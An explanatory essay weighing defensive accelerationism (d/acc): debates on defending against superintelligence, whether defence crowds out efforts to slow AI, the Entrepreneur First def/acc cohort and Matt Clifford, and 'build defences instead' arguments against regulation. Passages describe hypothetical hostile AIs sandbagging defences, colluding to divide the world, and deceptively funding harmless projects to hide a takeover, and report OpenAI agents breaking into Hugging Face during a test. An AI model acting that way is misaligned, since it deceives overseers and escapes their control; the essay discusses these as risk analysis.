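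Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than his story, and agreed with Buterin that one dominant AI is not the only path. His main reply was that he expects hostile AIs or their offshoots to be doing nearly all the inventing by 2029, including defences, because the leading company will have bought, partnered with or crushed its competitors. He thinks nobody else could build the loyal analyst until perhaps 2028, when OpenBrain's AI might already be working against them. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, added that hostile AIs could fail to produce any defence that threatened them, or produce a poor version.

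Kokotajlo also did not think that resisting an attack would be enough. Even if France protected its power grid from superintelligent hackers, it would still have to beat an enormous army of robots and drones. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario up to about 2035, and predicted that the attempt would expose these problems.

Kokotajlo and the people who replied to him disagreed about how far behind a defender could safely be. Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead would probably decide the outcome. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought six months might not matter much if the AI needed years to build physical infrastructure and take over. Lukas Finnveden worried that several rival AIs could all be hostile and agree to divide the world between them. Davidson replied that any one of them might do better by exposing the others to humans for a reward.

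So the premise is too strong as a claim about every possible superintelligence. It is much more convincing about a superintelligence with no capable rival. Buterin nearly says this himself, since he thinks defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, warned after the encryption announcements that AI will gain abilities people had not considered in advance. A stockpile chosen for the dangers people can list today could miss one of the others.

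Safety critics want governments to stop any one developer getting far ahead by holding the leader back. The alternative is for other developers to catch up. Buterin's reply calls for both slower development and wider access. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), by late 2026 he was still arguing for broader access to open-weight AI, meaning models that anybody with the hardware can download and alter. Nielsen illustrates the danger with an experiment in which a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model and made it far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Narrowing the gap through open models may prevent a dictatorship by one AI, but it also gives people dangerous capabilities that nobody can then take away. Buterin does deny that pushing the frontier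 forward is good just because the developer publishes the result.

### Does building crowd out braking?

Of the critics' claims, the claim that defensive work displaces efforts to restrain AI has the least support, and it is the only one that would make d/acc harmful rather than just inadequate. A researcher who spends the year on air filters can't spend it drafting a treaty, but many people who build filters would never have worked on treaties anyway. Hearing about one danger from AI may also make politicians more willing to act on others.

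*PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, an essay on strategy, suggests one way that displacement could happen. It points out that public opinion turns against technologies after visible disasters, and that nuclear power stagnated for decades after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. People who want AI to advance quickly should therefore welcome reasonable safety measures, since a disaster could bring open-ended restrictions. By the same logic, good defences might prevent the disaster that would have made the public demand a slowdown. This is plausible, but it applies to any measure that prevents accidents, including the regulations that safety advocates want. Few of them would accept a medium-sized catastrophe as a way to turn public opinion.

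People in AI safety were not campaigning for a slowdown even before d/acc existed, which makes it harder to blame the label. In December 2022, almost a year before Buterin named it, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* complained that people in the field tended to dismiss slowing down without much thought. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* also asks why effective altruists and safety researchers have not made a pause a top priority. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* says that slowing AI through regulation "cannot possibly work". If that were true, d/acc would have little of value to displace, but the essay's confidence is no better supported than the opposite view.

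Interest in slowing AI continued into the autumn of 2026. On 3 November, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, according to Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*. A "yes" on 28 of them would restrict construction. Five days later Buterin defended the movement against its critics. He argued that better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years what bigger ones could do in two, that the delay would give people time to "better harden the world", and that it would barely slow science. He thus explicitly combined defence with delay. But his first argument also shows the limits of restricting data centres, because a two-year delay is short compared with a nine-year upgrade.

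Obsolete reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The article's writer once made a pause button his main recommendation, but now thinks it wholly inadequate because he wants the whole project stopped. His complaint resembles the one against d/acc, though he applies it to a measure meant to slow AI down. An agreeable half-measure can draw support away from a stronger demand, but people will always disagree about which measures are half-measures.

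These examples show that the same person can back both, but not that most people do. None of these writers identifies a legislator, donor or campaign group that dropped a proposal to slow AI after taking up defence, which would be more telling. Support for defence from AI companies doesn't settle the matter either. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly endorsed faster post-quantum upgrades, but this endorsement did not require any of them to train a smaller model.

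### From "not enough" to "harmful"

If the critics are right that superintelligence is close, that defences will arrive late, and that no defence would stop a hostile superintelligence, then d/acc is not enough. But to conclude that d/acc favours acceleration, they would also have to show that it displaces a lot of effort that would otherwise go into slowing AI down.

In a hypothetical example, AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a campaign to slow it has a 30% chance of succeeding, and success would halve the danger. With the campaign alone, the average risk is 8.5%. Adding defences that cut the remaining risk by a tenth would lower it to about 7.9%, even if they distracted people enough to reduce the campaign's chances to 25%. The defences would do net harm only if they reduced the campaign's chances below about 11%. If they eliminated its chances, the risk would rise from 8.5%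 to 9%.

A critic could reasonably choose other numbers. Someone who thinks defences are almost useless against superintelligence would set their benefit near zero, and then even slight crowding-out would outweigh it. The less defences can do, the less crowding-out it takes for them to do more harm than good, so Kokotajlo's dispute with Buterin matters to the politics as well as the technology.

The argument's conclusion is only about d/acc *without brakes*, so adding brakes would answer it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a strong case for "building the brakes", meaning creating the ability to hold back AI capabilities if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. This doesn't require deciding to stop today. Buterin's July 2025 reply lists slowing superintelligent AI first among its policy implications. He wrote that superintelligent AI would be less risky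 if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less risky still in 30. He thought a treaty on the most advanced hardware was probably the least intrusive and most robust way to slow it. He also noted that the verifiable chips useful for cyber defence would help inspectors check such a treaty, which is an example of defensive work making restraint easier.

The conclusion is therefore a very good fit for a company that adopts the accelerating half of d/acc and ignores the treaty, but not for his version. Earlier that year, he had already conceded that his first essay lacked a way to slow dangerous work.

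### When misuse counts against an idea

Defenders of d/acc usually respond that an idea shouldn't be judged by the people who abuse its name. This is generally right. People don't dismiss medicine as a fraud just because fraudsters sell useless pills.

An idea is harder to excuse for its misuse when the misuse is easy to predict and the idea offers no protection against it. Buterin predicted the misuse of defensive accelerationism himself when he told 80,000 Hours that people redescribe existing work to fit his recommendations. The weak reading of "differential" offers no protection, since an impostor can satisfy it by adding a few defences, but the strong reading offers some because outsiders can ask which projects its followers turned down.

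Kokotajlo describes a kind of misuse that would be hard to detect even this way. He imagines a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its hostile AI "ostentatiously funding" all sorts of d/acc projects except those that would prevent a takeover. Each project might be useful. The deception would lie in what they didn't fund, and outsiders would never agree that a missing project was evidence of bad intent. He compares this with OpenAI, which he thinks could spend much more on preventing a concentration of power but can do "something vaguely related to democratic AI" instead without causing a scandal. The same reasoning applies to any company that chooses its own defensive projects.

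Davidson suggested that the company's staff could check the AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defences, asking human experts for another 50, and being suspicious if the AI had missed something excellent. Kokotajlo doubted that this would work. He thought that OpenAI was quite possibly pursuing none of the ten measures that outside experts would rank as best for preventing a concentration of power, and that nobody was making a fuss about it. Finnveden replied that pressure from a few non-profits might achieve little, but that pressure from the government and most of civil society would have a substantial effect, and that a company's whole staff would have that sort of power over its AI. Kokotajlo accepted this as fair but expected the leadership to trust the AI.

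The method needs someone who can demand an answer. A list of missing projects would embarrass a d/acc fund only if its donors, founders or rivals cared about the list, and d/acc gives nobody the job of enforcement. That is a weakness, but supporters could repair it without giving up the idea by publishing what they declined to build alongside what they built.

### The same charge against AI safety

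If predictable misuse counts against defensive accelerationism, it counts against AI safety too. Some critics describe the founders of Anthropic, several of whom had helped to scale up the GPT models at OpenAI, as "moderate accelerationists". The critics accept that these researchers worried about safety and sometimes tried to delay releases, but argue that the researchers still chose courses of action that sped AI up significantly, and gave flawed safety reasons for doing so. The term is vague and can wrongly suggest sympathy with e/acc, but the critics use it to describe what the founders did, whatever they intended.

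Nielsen extends the charge from one company to the whole field of technical alignment, which is work on AI systems themselves to make them controllable and make them do what users want. Its methods include training a model on people's ratings of its answers and training it to follow written principles. He believes nearly all of this work at the leading companies also serves their business. He cites Tay as evidence of the incentive. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in 2016, and it quickly learned from users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. A chatbot that doesn't do this is safer and also much easier to sell. Nielsen thinks this creates a loop in which alignment researchers help companies spread their systems faster, and the companies then train more alignment researchers.

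He attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 and declined any further involvement, so he has followed his own advice, giving something up to do so. He also admits to doubts about that choice, and wonders whether working towards superintelligence might be the only way to help create a good future, as many people at the leading companies presumably believe.

Buterin made the counter-charge more sharply in November 2026, in a reply to Alexander. Alexander had argued against SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the idea that people who think their AI company is reckless should leave and explain why in public. He preferred that safety-minded companies race to a lead and then use it to work on safety. Buterin compared this strategy with a technology entrepreneur's openly nationalistic call to win the race. He wrote that one was thoughtful and the other domineering, but that they were "functionally"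 basically the same. Supporters of both say that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good guys, and that they should therefore build it first.

This is a strong reply to someone who works at a frontier AI company and dismisses d/acc as an excuse for acceleration. It doesn't work against Mowshowitz, who opposed Alexander too and thinks people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. He can apply the same standard to a safety team and to a startup that describes its work as defensive.

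The counter-charge doesn't clear d/acc either, since both movements can provide excuses. AI safety may even have done more to speed AI up, because alignment work improves the products that frontier companies sell. Defensive technology such as air filters doesn't make chatbots more useful, but AI models that find software flaws might, and much of the money in defensive technology could go to products of that kind.

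## How have investors and startup programmes used the label?

Entrepreneur First (EF) recruits individuals and helps them find co-founders and start companies. In May 2024 its co-founder Matt Clifford announced a small London cohort for people who wanted to build defensive technology, a theme he called "def/acc". In the launch post, *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024), he described def/acc as building technology to protect people from threats such as pandemics, cybercrime, powerful AI and nuclear war. He recommended Buterin's essay and Nielsen's commentary on it.

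### What EF offered

Participants would receive a stipend for 12 weeks while they looked for a co-founder and an idea. EF could then invest $125,000 for 8% of the company, which values it at about $1.56 million. It would add another $125,000 through a SAFE, an agreement that turns into shares when the company next raises money. The teams EF chose would get 12 more weeks of help.

Entrepreneurs First (EF) offered the def/acc cohort the same investment as its general programme, up to $250,000 in two parts of $125,000. Clifford also promised to run the cohort himself and advise every team that EF funded. The cohort offered access to well-known people, including Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; Kate Bingham, who had chaired Britain's Vaccine Taskforce; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Microsoft offered the startups up to $350,000 in credits for Azure, its cloud service,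 which they could spend on training and fine-tuning AI models.

Clifford described what he was looking for in a list of questions. He asked what would make a world with millions or billions of AI agents go well, what governments would need against terrorists with better hacking tools, and how people could keep a shared sense of reality. He also asked how technology could preserve human agency and how it could stop another pandemic. He didn't name any kind of project that EF would refuse.

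Some good answers to these questions would also speed AI up. A system that verifies the identity of AI agents might make them safer to use, but it would also help companies deploy millions more of them. Someone could answer the question about terrorists with a closed surveillance tool, which Buterin would probably reject because he wants defence without more central power. Clifford's version also emphasizes defence but doesn't require decentralization.

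He wrote that better defensive technology is "close to a free lunch", whatever people believe about regulation. That is nearly true of air filters, but less so of missile defence, which he used as an example. A country that can stop its enemy's missiles can attack with less fear of retaliation, which is partly why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences in 1972. Nielsen had raised this general problem in the commentary that Clifford recommended.

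In *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*, a guide for people who want to found safety organizations, Chris_Leong predicted that the cohort would produce a wide variety of startups. He thought some might reduce the risk of human extinction, while others might make autonomous weapons or diagnostic medical software, which generally wouldn't increase that risk but might not reduce it either.

### Where are the companies now?

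That prediction is hard to check. Clifford announced the cohort before it had any companies, and Microsoft named none when it announced the credits. On his website, Clifford says he ran the programme in 2024 and lists some of the companies EF has funded, but the list isn't limited to the def/acc cohort. It includes Accurx, a healthcare software company that dates from 2016. None of these accounts identifies which companies came from the cohort, so they don't show how many survive or what they do.

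Asymmetric Security, an Entrepreneurs First (EF) company, is roughly the kind of company Clifford wanted, though EF's directory doesn't connect it with the cohort. EF says Alexis Carlier and Zainab Ali Majid founded it in 2025. Carlier had led AI security programmes at the research organization RAND, and Majid had investigated hacking incidents for large companies. They use AI to investigate business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals take over or imitate a company's email account, usually to divert payments. EF's directory advertises the service at half the price of other firms'.

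Investigating a past break-in is clearly defensive, but the company also works on "reinforcement learning environments" based on real incidents, according to Founder Lodge's *Asymmetric Security*, a directory entry containing the company's own description. These environments are simulated tasks on which an AI model practises and receives a score. The company wants them to improve its own defensive AI and that of frontier AI companies. The entry also records a $4.2 million funding round in January 2026.

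A model trained to reconstruct a cyber intrusion might also get better at long computer tasks in general, or at understanding how attackers get in. The company could therefore help defenders and advance general AI capability with the same product. Its description doesn't show which frontier companies have used the environments or how much their models improved. Carlier told SecurityWeek that the company exists to "accelerate AI cyberdefense" and to give defenders an overwhelming advantage. That is a good defensive aim, but attackers might benefit too.

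### Matt Clifford's other jobs

Clifford's critics focused mostly on his work for the British government. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, a register from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives the dates of his appointments. He was the prime minister's representative to the AI Safety Summit from August to November 2023, and has said he co-led its negotiations. From 22 July to 3 September 2024 he was lead reviewer of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's strategy for getting more out of AI. EF was still accepting applications for the def/acc cohort when he began the review, and the cohort was due to start on 2 September, the day before his role ended.

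The government published the plan in January 2025 and promised to carry out all 50 of its recommendations. According to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*, these included getting data centres built faster. Clifford became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities the same month and announced in June that he was leaving for personal reasons, as Nugent (2025) reported in *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI*.

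This is consistent with Clifford's own account of def/acc, which he called the best way to speed up technological progress while taking risk seriously. He wanted more AI and more protection from it, so def/acc, as he used the term, gave him no reason to object to a national plan for building AI infrastructure faster. This supports the constraint claim in one prominent case, but it doesn't support the use claim, because the critics don't quote him citing def/acc to justify the plan.

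According to ITPro's account of a Financial Times report, some critics thought he had too much influence for someone unelected whose focus was AI safety, and one found it "puzzling" that he could go from running the safety summit to shaping the government's AI strategy. Others thought he was too close to the industry. After he argued that AI companies should be allowed to train on copyrighted work, the film director Beeban Kidron said that a government that listens only to people who would benefit from a policy will be told it is a great idea.

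In January 2025, the newsletter Democracy for Sale reported in *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment* that Clifford had sat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund that invests in AI, while he wrote the plan. The role was missing from his public register, but the newsletter understood that he had told DSIT about it and that the department had left it out, so the headline is a little unfair to him. Clifford replied that the role was unpaid, that he had attended no meetings and advised on no AI company, and that he believed DSIT's safeguards dealt with any conflict.

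Under those safeguards, he had to stay out of EF's investment decisions while he was the prime minister's adviser and for ten weeks afterwards. He also could not advise EF's companies if a significant part of their business was AI, including AI safety tools, unless DSIT's top official released him in writing. If the def/acc cohort kept to its timetable, these restrictions began about halfway through its second 12 weeks, when he had promised to be advising its teams. They did constrain a def/acc investor, but they came from a civil service rule about conflicts of interest.

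DSIT first published the register in October 2024, a month after the review's listed end date, and its detailed conditions cover only the later adviser job. So the critics had a reasonable complaint about transparency during the review. That complaint would be equally reasonable whether or not Clifford knew about def/acc.

In September 2026 Matt Clifford joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious science. An MP called holding both roles a "clear conflict of interest", according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. A government department had reviewed and approved the arrangement, according to Stan's *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026), but Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA five days after joining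 Anthropic. He said he didn't want the new job to distract from ARIA's work, while the Guardian reported that MPs had forced him out. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (2026) complained that British startups would now be competing with the man meant to champion them. Clifford replied to openDemocracy, insisting that nobody had asked him to resign.

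The move would be hard to reconcile with Buterin's advice not to work for a company that speeds up frontier, fully autonomous AI development, but Clifford never adopted that advice. He had invited an Anthropic co-founder to help with the cohort, so he evidently did not think def/acc required people to avoid frontier companies. When he joined, he said that people everywhere want real agency over how AI is built and used, and that Anthropic takes this seriously.

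### Crypto, "decentralized AI" and "OFFENSE"

In January 2025, Buterin criticized two groups. One was self-described d/acc adherents whose focus is "OFFENSE". The other was people who are excited about "decentralized AI", roughly AI that no single company controls, and who in his view pay too little attention to defence. He described both as taking e/acc and decentralizing it. He named nobody and gave no numbers, so his complaint shows that some people use the label this way, but not how many.

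He also made the label easy for the cryptocurrency industry to use. He called d/acc an extension of crypto's values to other technologies, and thought crypto users would make good early adopters. He listed a "breakout year" for prediction markets, where people bet on future events, among the successes of d/acc's first year, and noted that many of the largest run on blockchains. A prediction market company that called itself d/acc could fairly cite him.

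Some crypto work has a better claim to the label. Buterin pointed out that formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program behaves as intended, protects Ethereum wallets and could also protect other computers from attack. This overlap is real, even though Buterin has an obvious interest in it as a co-founder of Ethereum, much as an investor in cybersecurity has an interest in calling cybersecurity defensive.

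He admitted that d/acc fits awkwardly with ordinary business. Avoiding central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models", he wrote, and the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, are proprietary. Several organizations that his fund Balvi supports have built successful businesses on open source, but he thought other important projects would need continuing grants.

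Buterin repeated a common criticism that people who fund public goods favour insiders and reward "what sounds good, rather than what is good". This is a serious problem for grants to projects labelled "defensive", because the label itself sounds good.

Under deep funding, his proposed remedy, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a particular outcome, and by how much. This spares them from judging a project's value to humanity, which people do badly. In a well-known study, people offered to pay roughly $80 whether the money would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Each juror compares a small random sample of projects in this way. Anyone can then submit an AI model that estimates all the other comparisons, and the final result is the weighted mix of models that best fits the jurors' answers.

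This could help funders find useful work that nobody notices. But jurors compare how much projects contribute, so a tool that helps defenders a lot and attackers even more could still score well unless the organizers also ask about harm.

More than a year later, supporters still thought this sort of checking was missing. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, an essay for the funding platform Gitcoin, Owocki (2026) wrote that d/acc "has a funding problem". He wanted people to map the field, check whether projects reduce harm, and fund those that do.

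### What the programmes exclude

Entrepreneurs First (EF) also ran an *AI Security Hackathon* with BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work on AI safety. The event invited 30 technical people to spend 12 hours on projects that contribute to AI security or safety and are "venture scalable", meaning they could grow into the kind of large company that venture capitalists want. Suggested projects included detecting AI-generated voice fraud and building security infrastructure for frontier models. The organizers used the def/acc name only to introduce Clifford, so the hackathon is better seen as closely related to the 2024 cohort than as another use of the label.

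| Programme | Date | Money | Stated criteria | What it excludes | Does it fund general AI capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF def/acc cohort | From September 2024 | Up to $250,000 per company | Protects people from major threats | No class of project stated | Unknown, because no list of its companies is to hand |
| Azure credits for the cohort | Autumn 2024 | Up to $350,000 | Membership of the cohort | No class of project stated | Possibly, since startups could train models with them |
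| EF and BlueDot hackathon | After Clifford left government in 2025 | Over £2,000 in prizes | Helps AI safety or security and is venture scalable | Projects that can't become large businesses | Unknown, because the announcement predates the projects |
| Balvi | Active by January 2025 | Buterin's essay gives no total | Fights airborne disease and is open source | Closed-source projects | Unlikely, given its field |

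None of the four offers lists a type of dangerous project that would be refused. Balvi publishes a firm condition and the hackathon has a commercial one, but neither is about harm. Four offers, three of them involving the same incubator, are too few to describe everyone who uses the label, but they match the constraint claim's description of programmes that select defensive products without ruling out dangerous ones.

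EF's and Balvi's conditions also conflict. A team that wanted to give away the design of a cheap air monitor might suit Balvi but struggle to persuade a venture capitalist. If the team wanted to patent the monitor and sell it to offices in London instead, it might suit EF, but Balvi would turn it down. Both conditions affect who owns the monitor and who can afford it, but neither concerns whether it could hurt anyone.

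### Choosing a direction without refusing anyone

A funder can still change the direction of technology by backing only defence, since founders may spend years on one company and advisers have limited time. If EF gave someone building pandemic sensors a place that would otherwise have gone to someone building a general AI agent, it shifted support towards defence, even without announcing a ban on AI agents.

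An investor gives up less by choosing a defensive founder if the other founder can get the same money through another programme. EF kept its general programme, so an applicant whose idea wasn't defensive enough for Clifford could apply there on similar terms. The def/acc cohort would then add defensive companies to EF's portfolio without removing any others. That could be good for the world, but it is closer to what Andreessen would accept than to what Bostrom recommended.

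Suppose a programme's cohort produces ten defensive companies. Without the programme, six of the founding teams would have built much the same thing, three would have made ordinary business software, and one would have gone to a frontier AI company. The programme therefore changed the direction of four teams, although a list of its portfolio would suggest ten, and it diverted only one team from frontier AI.

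The hackathon's organizers described impact as "magnitude * direction" and wrote that most people in AI safety worry too much about direction and too little about magnitude. The formula is sensible, but it also means that a startup that turns out to help attackers does more damage if it grows. The organizers said the event was how founders would make sure the direction stayed positive, but 12 hours is little time for that.

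They were also recruiting partly from people who worked on AI safety and had never considered founding a company. If one of these people leaves a research job to sell fraud detection to banks, the banks' customers are better protected and the investors may profit. But the programme has moved someone from one kind of safety work to another, without drawing anyone away from the companies building frontier AI.

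## Is "build defences instead" used as an argument against AI regulation?

Someone can argue that better defences make regulation unnecessary without ever having heard of d/acc, and a d/acc supporter can want defences and regulation together. The use claim therefore needs evidence that opponents of regulation cite d/acc itself, not just that they talk about defence. Three questions help to separate the label from the argument in what investors, companies and campaigners have published:

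- Do they use the term d/acc?
- Do they offer defence in addition to regulation, or in place of it?
- Do they support anything that would slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day?

Critics would have a clear example if someone used the term "defensive accelerationism", proposed defences instead of regulation, and supported nothing that would slow AI down.

### An argument older than the name

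Andreessen (2023) made the "build defences instead" argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, more than five months before Buterin coined the name "defensive accelerationism". He dismissed four common fears about AI, including that it will kill everyone, but accepted a fifth, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things.

He thought a ban couldn't prevent this. AI is "math and code", which anyone can learn from free online courses, so stopping it would take a world government that watched every computer. He saw no need for new laws either, because hacking, theft and making biological weapons are already crimes. To prevent those crimes, he proposed using AI "as a defensive tool" for cyberdefence, biological defence and hunting terrorists, since the abilities that help attackers also help the people whose job is to stop them. To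 counter fake videos, he suggested cryptographic signatures that would let people prove who they are and which content is real. He expected the world to become much safer if everyone who was trying to ban AI worked on defence instead.

Andreessen proposed defence in place of regulation, and nothing in his plan would slow frontier AI. He wanted AI companies to build "as fast and aggressively as they can" and wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI.

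His argument is weaker than it looks because it treats a ban as the main alternative. A law requiring developers to test their models wouldn't need a world government to enforce it, since only a few companies in 2023 could afford to train the most capable models. Criminal law also does little to make developers careful. It can punish someone who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, but the company that released the model without testing it may not have committed any crime.

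In notes on a copy of the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs asked who would build all these defences if Andreessen wanted the government to stay out of AI. The question is slightly unfair, because Andreessen did ask governments to work with companies on defence. But he didn't propose a budget or say which part of government should do the work.

Andreessen also made the "cover" charge against supporters of AI regulation. He borrowed an economists' story about Prohibition, in which Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers made money from the ban. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who want rules that keep out competitors as the bootleggers. Even when the Baptists are right, he wrote, "they are used as cover by manipulative and venal Bootleggers". The story also fits the charge against d/acc, with Buterin as the Baptist and an investor who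 dislikes regulation as the bootlegger, but only if the investor actually uses Buterin's argument.

### The fight over SB 1047

The main American proposal for regulating AI in 2024 was SB 1047, a California bill that was far from a ban. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune (train further). As Buterin described it, the bill required developers to test these models for safety before releasing them and made developers liable if they took too little care. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

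Many opponents called the bill a threat to open-source AI, though Buterin thought its cost thresholds spared all but the most powerful models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that some opponents were companies protecting their own interests, while others were scholars and advocates for progress. In their experience, many of the scholars and advocates had another objection. They thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority, because its reasons wouldn't convince anyone who didn't already share the assumptions behind the bill.

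Neither objection depends on building defences. A person could make both and still think that nobody should spend a penny on pandemic sensors.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, came closer to a defensive argument in an open letter that July, while the bill was still before the legislature. He argued that open-source AI would be safer because more people could inspect it, and that if everyone had access to similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep smaller bad actors in check. He was arguing for publishing models rather than against any particular law, but his argument would give a legislator a reason not to restrict open-source models.

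The "build defences instead" argument works better for some dangers than for others. A bank with thousands of computers may well find its own software flaws before a lone hacker does, but a hospital can't stop an engineered virus by owning more computers than the person who made it.

Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, reported that Zuckerberg had since accepted a need to hold some models back because of the risks of superintelligence. In August 2026 he again argued for open source and warned against letting control of superintelligence become too concentrated, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, replied by asking why Meta thought anyone could control something so much smarter than people, and he wanted governments to arrange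 a pause. Aguirre had a point, because spreading superintelligence widely might stop one company from dominating everyone else, but it doesn't make any of the systems easier to control.

### Resilience in place of restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the most careful case for relying on defence. They think AI will spread through society gradually, like electricity, and they want governments to concentrate on "resilience", society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them. They contrast this with "nonproliferation", their name for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it, bans on open-weight models and hardware export controls.

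Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that an AI model often lacks the information needed to determine whether a request is harmful. Suppose a criminal wants to trick an employee into revealing a password. The criminal can ask a model to summarize the employee's public posts and then to write a friendly, persuasive email. Neither task is malicious by itself, and the model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main protections have to come later, through email filters, browser warnings and staff training.

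They also think restrictions would be hard to enforce and dangerous to rely on. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training keeps getting cheaper. If a country's safety depends on keeping a model secret, one theft can undo it. They therefore want governments to improve the offence-defence balance by investing in defence "rather than attempting to restrict the technology itself". They warn that restricting AI development could backfire by taking good tools away from defenders.

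This sounds like Andreessen's position, but they support a good deal more regulation. They want transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. They also call the choice between regulation and innovation false. So they propose defence instead of limits on who can have AI, but alongside rules about what its developers must disclose.

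They also openly acknowledge that some of the measures they favour, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Their case therefore depends on superintelligence being unlikely to arrive soon. They call catastrophe from a misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero.

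In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argued against the journalist Derek Thompson's view that AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. It gave three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it restricts people before any harm occurs, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification should be.

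Their best evidence comes from software security. For years, programmers have used automated tools called fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone can download them, but defenders benefited because they could test their own systems more thoroughly than outsiders could. The authors admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

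They don't reject every measure that could slow AI companies down. They consider testing before release a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders more time, and they call American controls on chip exports modest. But they estimate that keeping dangerous abilities from becoming widely available would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models soon catch up. They may underrate a delay of that length. If hospitals could install a critical repair in six weeks, a three-month head start would be very valuable.

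Events since then have also tested their confidence in human oversight. They had argued that a system would have to prove reliable in less important work before people trusted it with serious decisions. But the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the testing that should have revealed the danger caused the damage. The break-in does support the other half of their argument, since better security at Hugging Face might have stopped it no matter who was attacking.

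Narayanan and Kapoor observe that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". That makes it an attractive policy for those companies, but it leaves governments to pass laws, find money and share warnings quickly with the people at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the American government is good at any of this, pointing out that it hasn't taken concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and auditing.

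A legislator could easily quote the objection to restrictions in "AI as Normal Technology" and then vote against paying for the defences. Neither author would be to blame, but the public would have neither restrictions nor defences. A review in Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship, predicted that people would misinterpret the phrase "AI as normal technology". The reviewer also pointed out that the paper's argument doesn't apply to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

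### The campaigns that don't mention defence

Political campaigns against AI regulation have mostly relied on other arguments. The best-funded of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 as a network of advocacy groups and super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The group had more than $100 million in commitments, according to its launch statement in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). Its supporters included Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Joe Lonsdale, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna.

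In a statement, Leading the Future promised to oppose efforts that would harm the economy by "unduly constraining or delaying AI development". Its leaders talked about economic growth, national security and staying ahead of China. The group did not mention d/acc or defensive technology in the statement, or ask for money to protect anyone from AI.

Andreessen's 2023 plan had five parts, one of which was a large defensive effort. The campaign his firm later supported kept the themes of building quickly and beating China, but its launch statement left defence out. That omission is surprising if defence is the respectable excuse for opposing regulation. However, a campaign that wants voters to feel good about AI has an obvious reason not to remind them that they need protection from it, and his firm may support defensive work in other ways.

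The campaign did take its model from Buterin's industry. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Leading the Future hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. Fairshake had spent $200 million in 2024 on candidates who favoured crypto. People like these were probably the most likely in American politics to have heard of d/acc, yet they didn't use the phrase when they launched an AI campaign.

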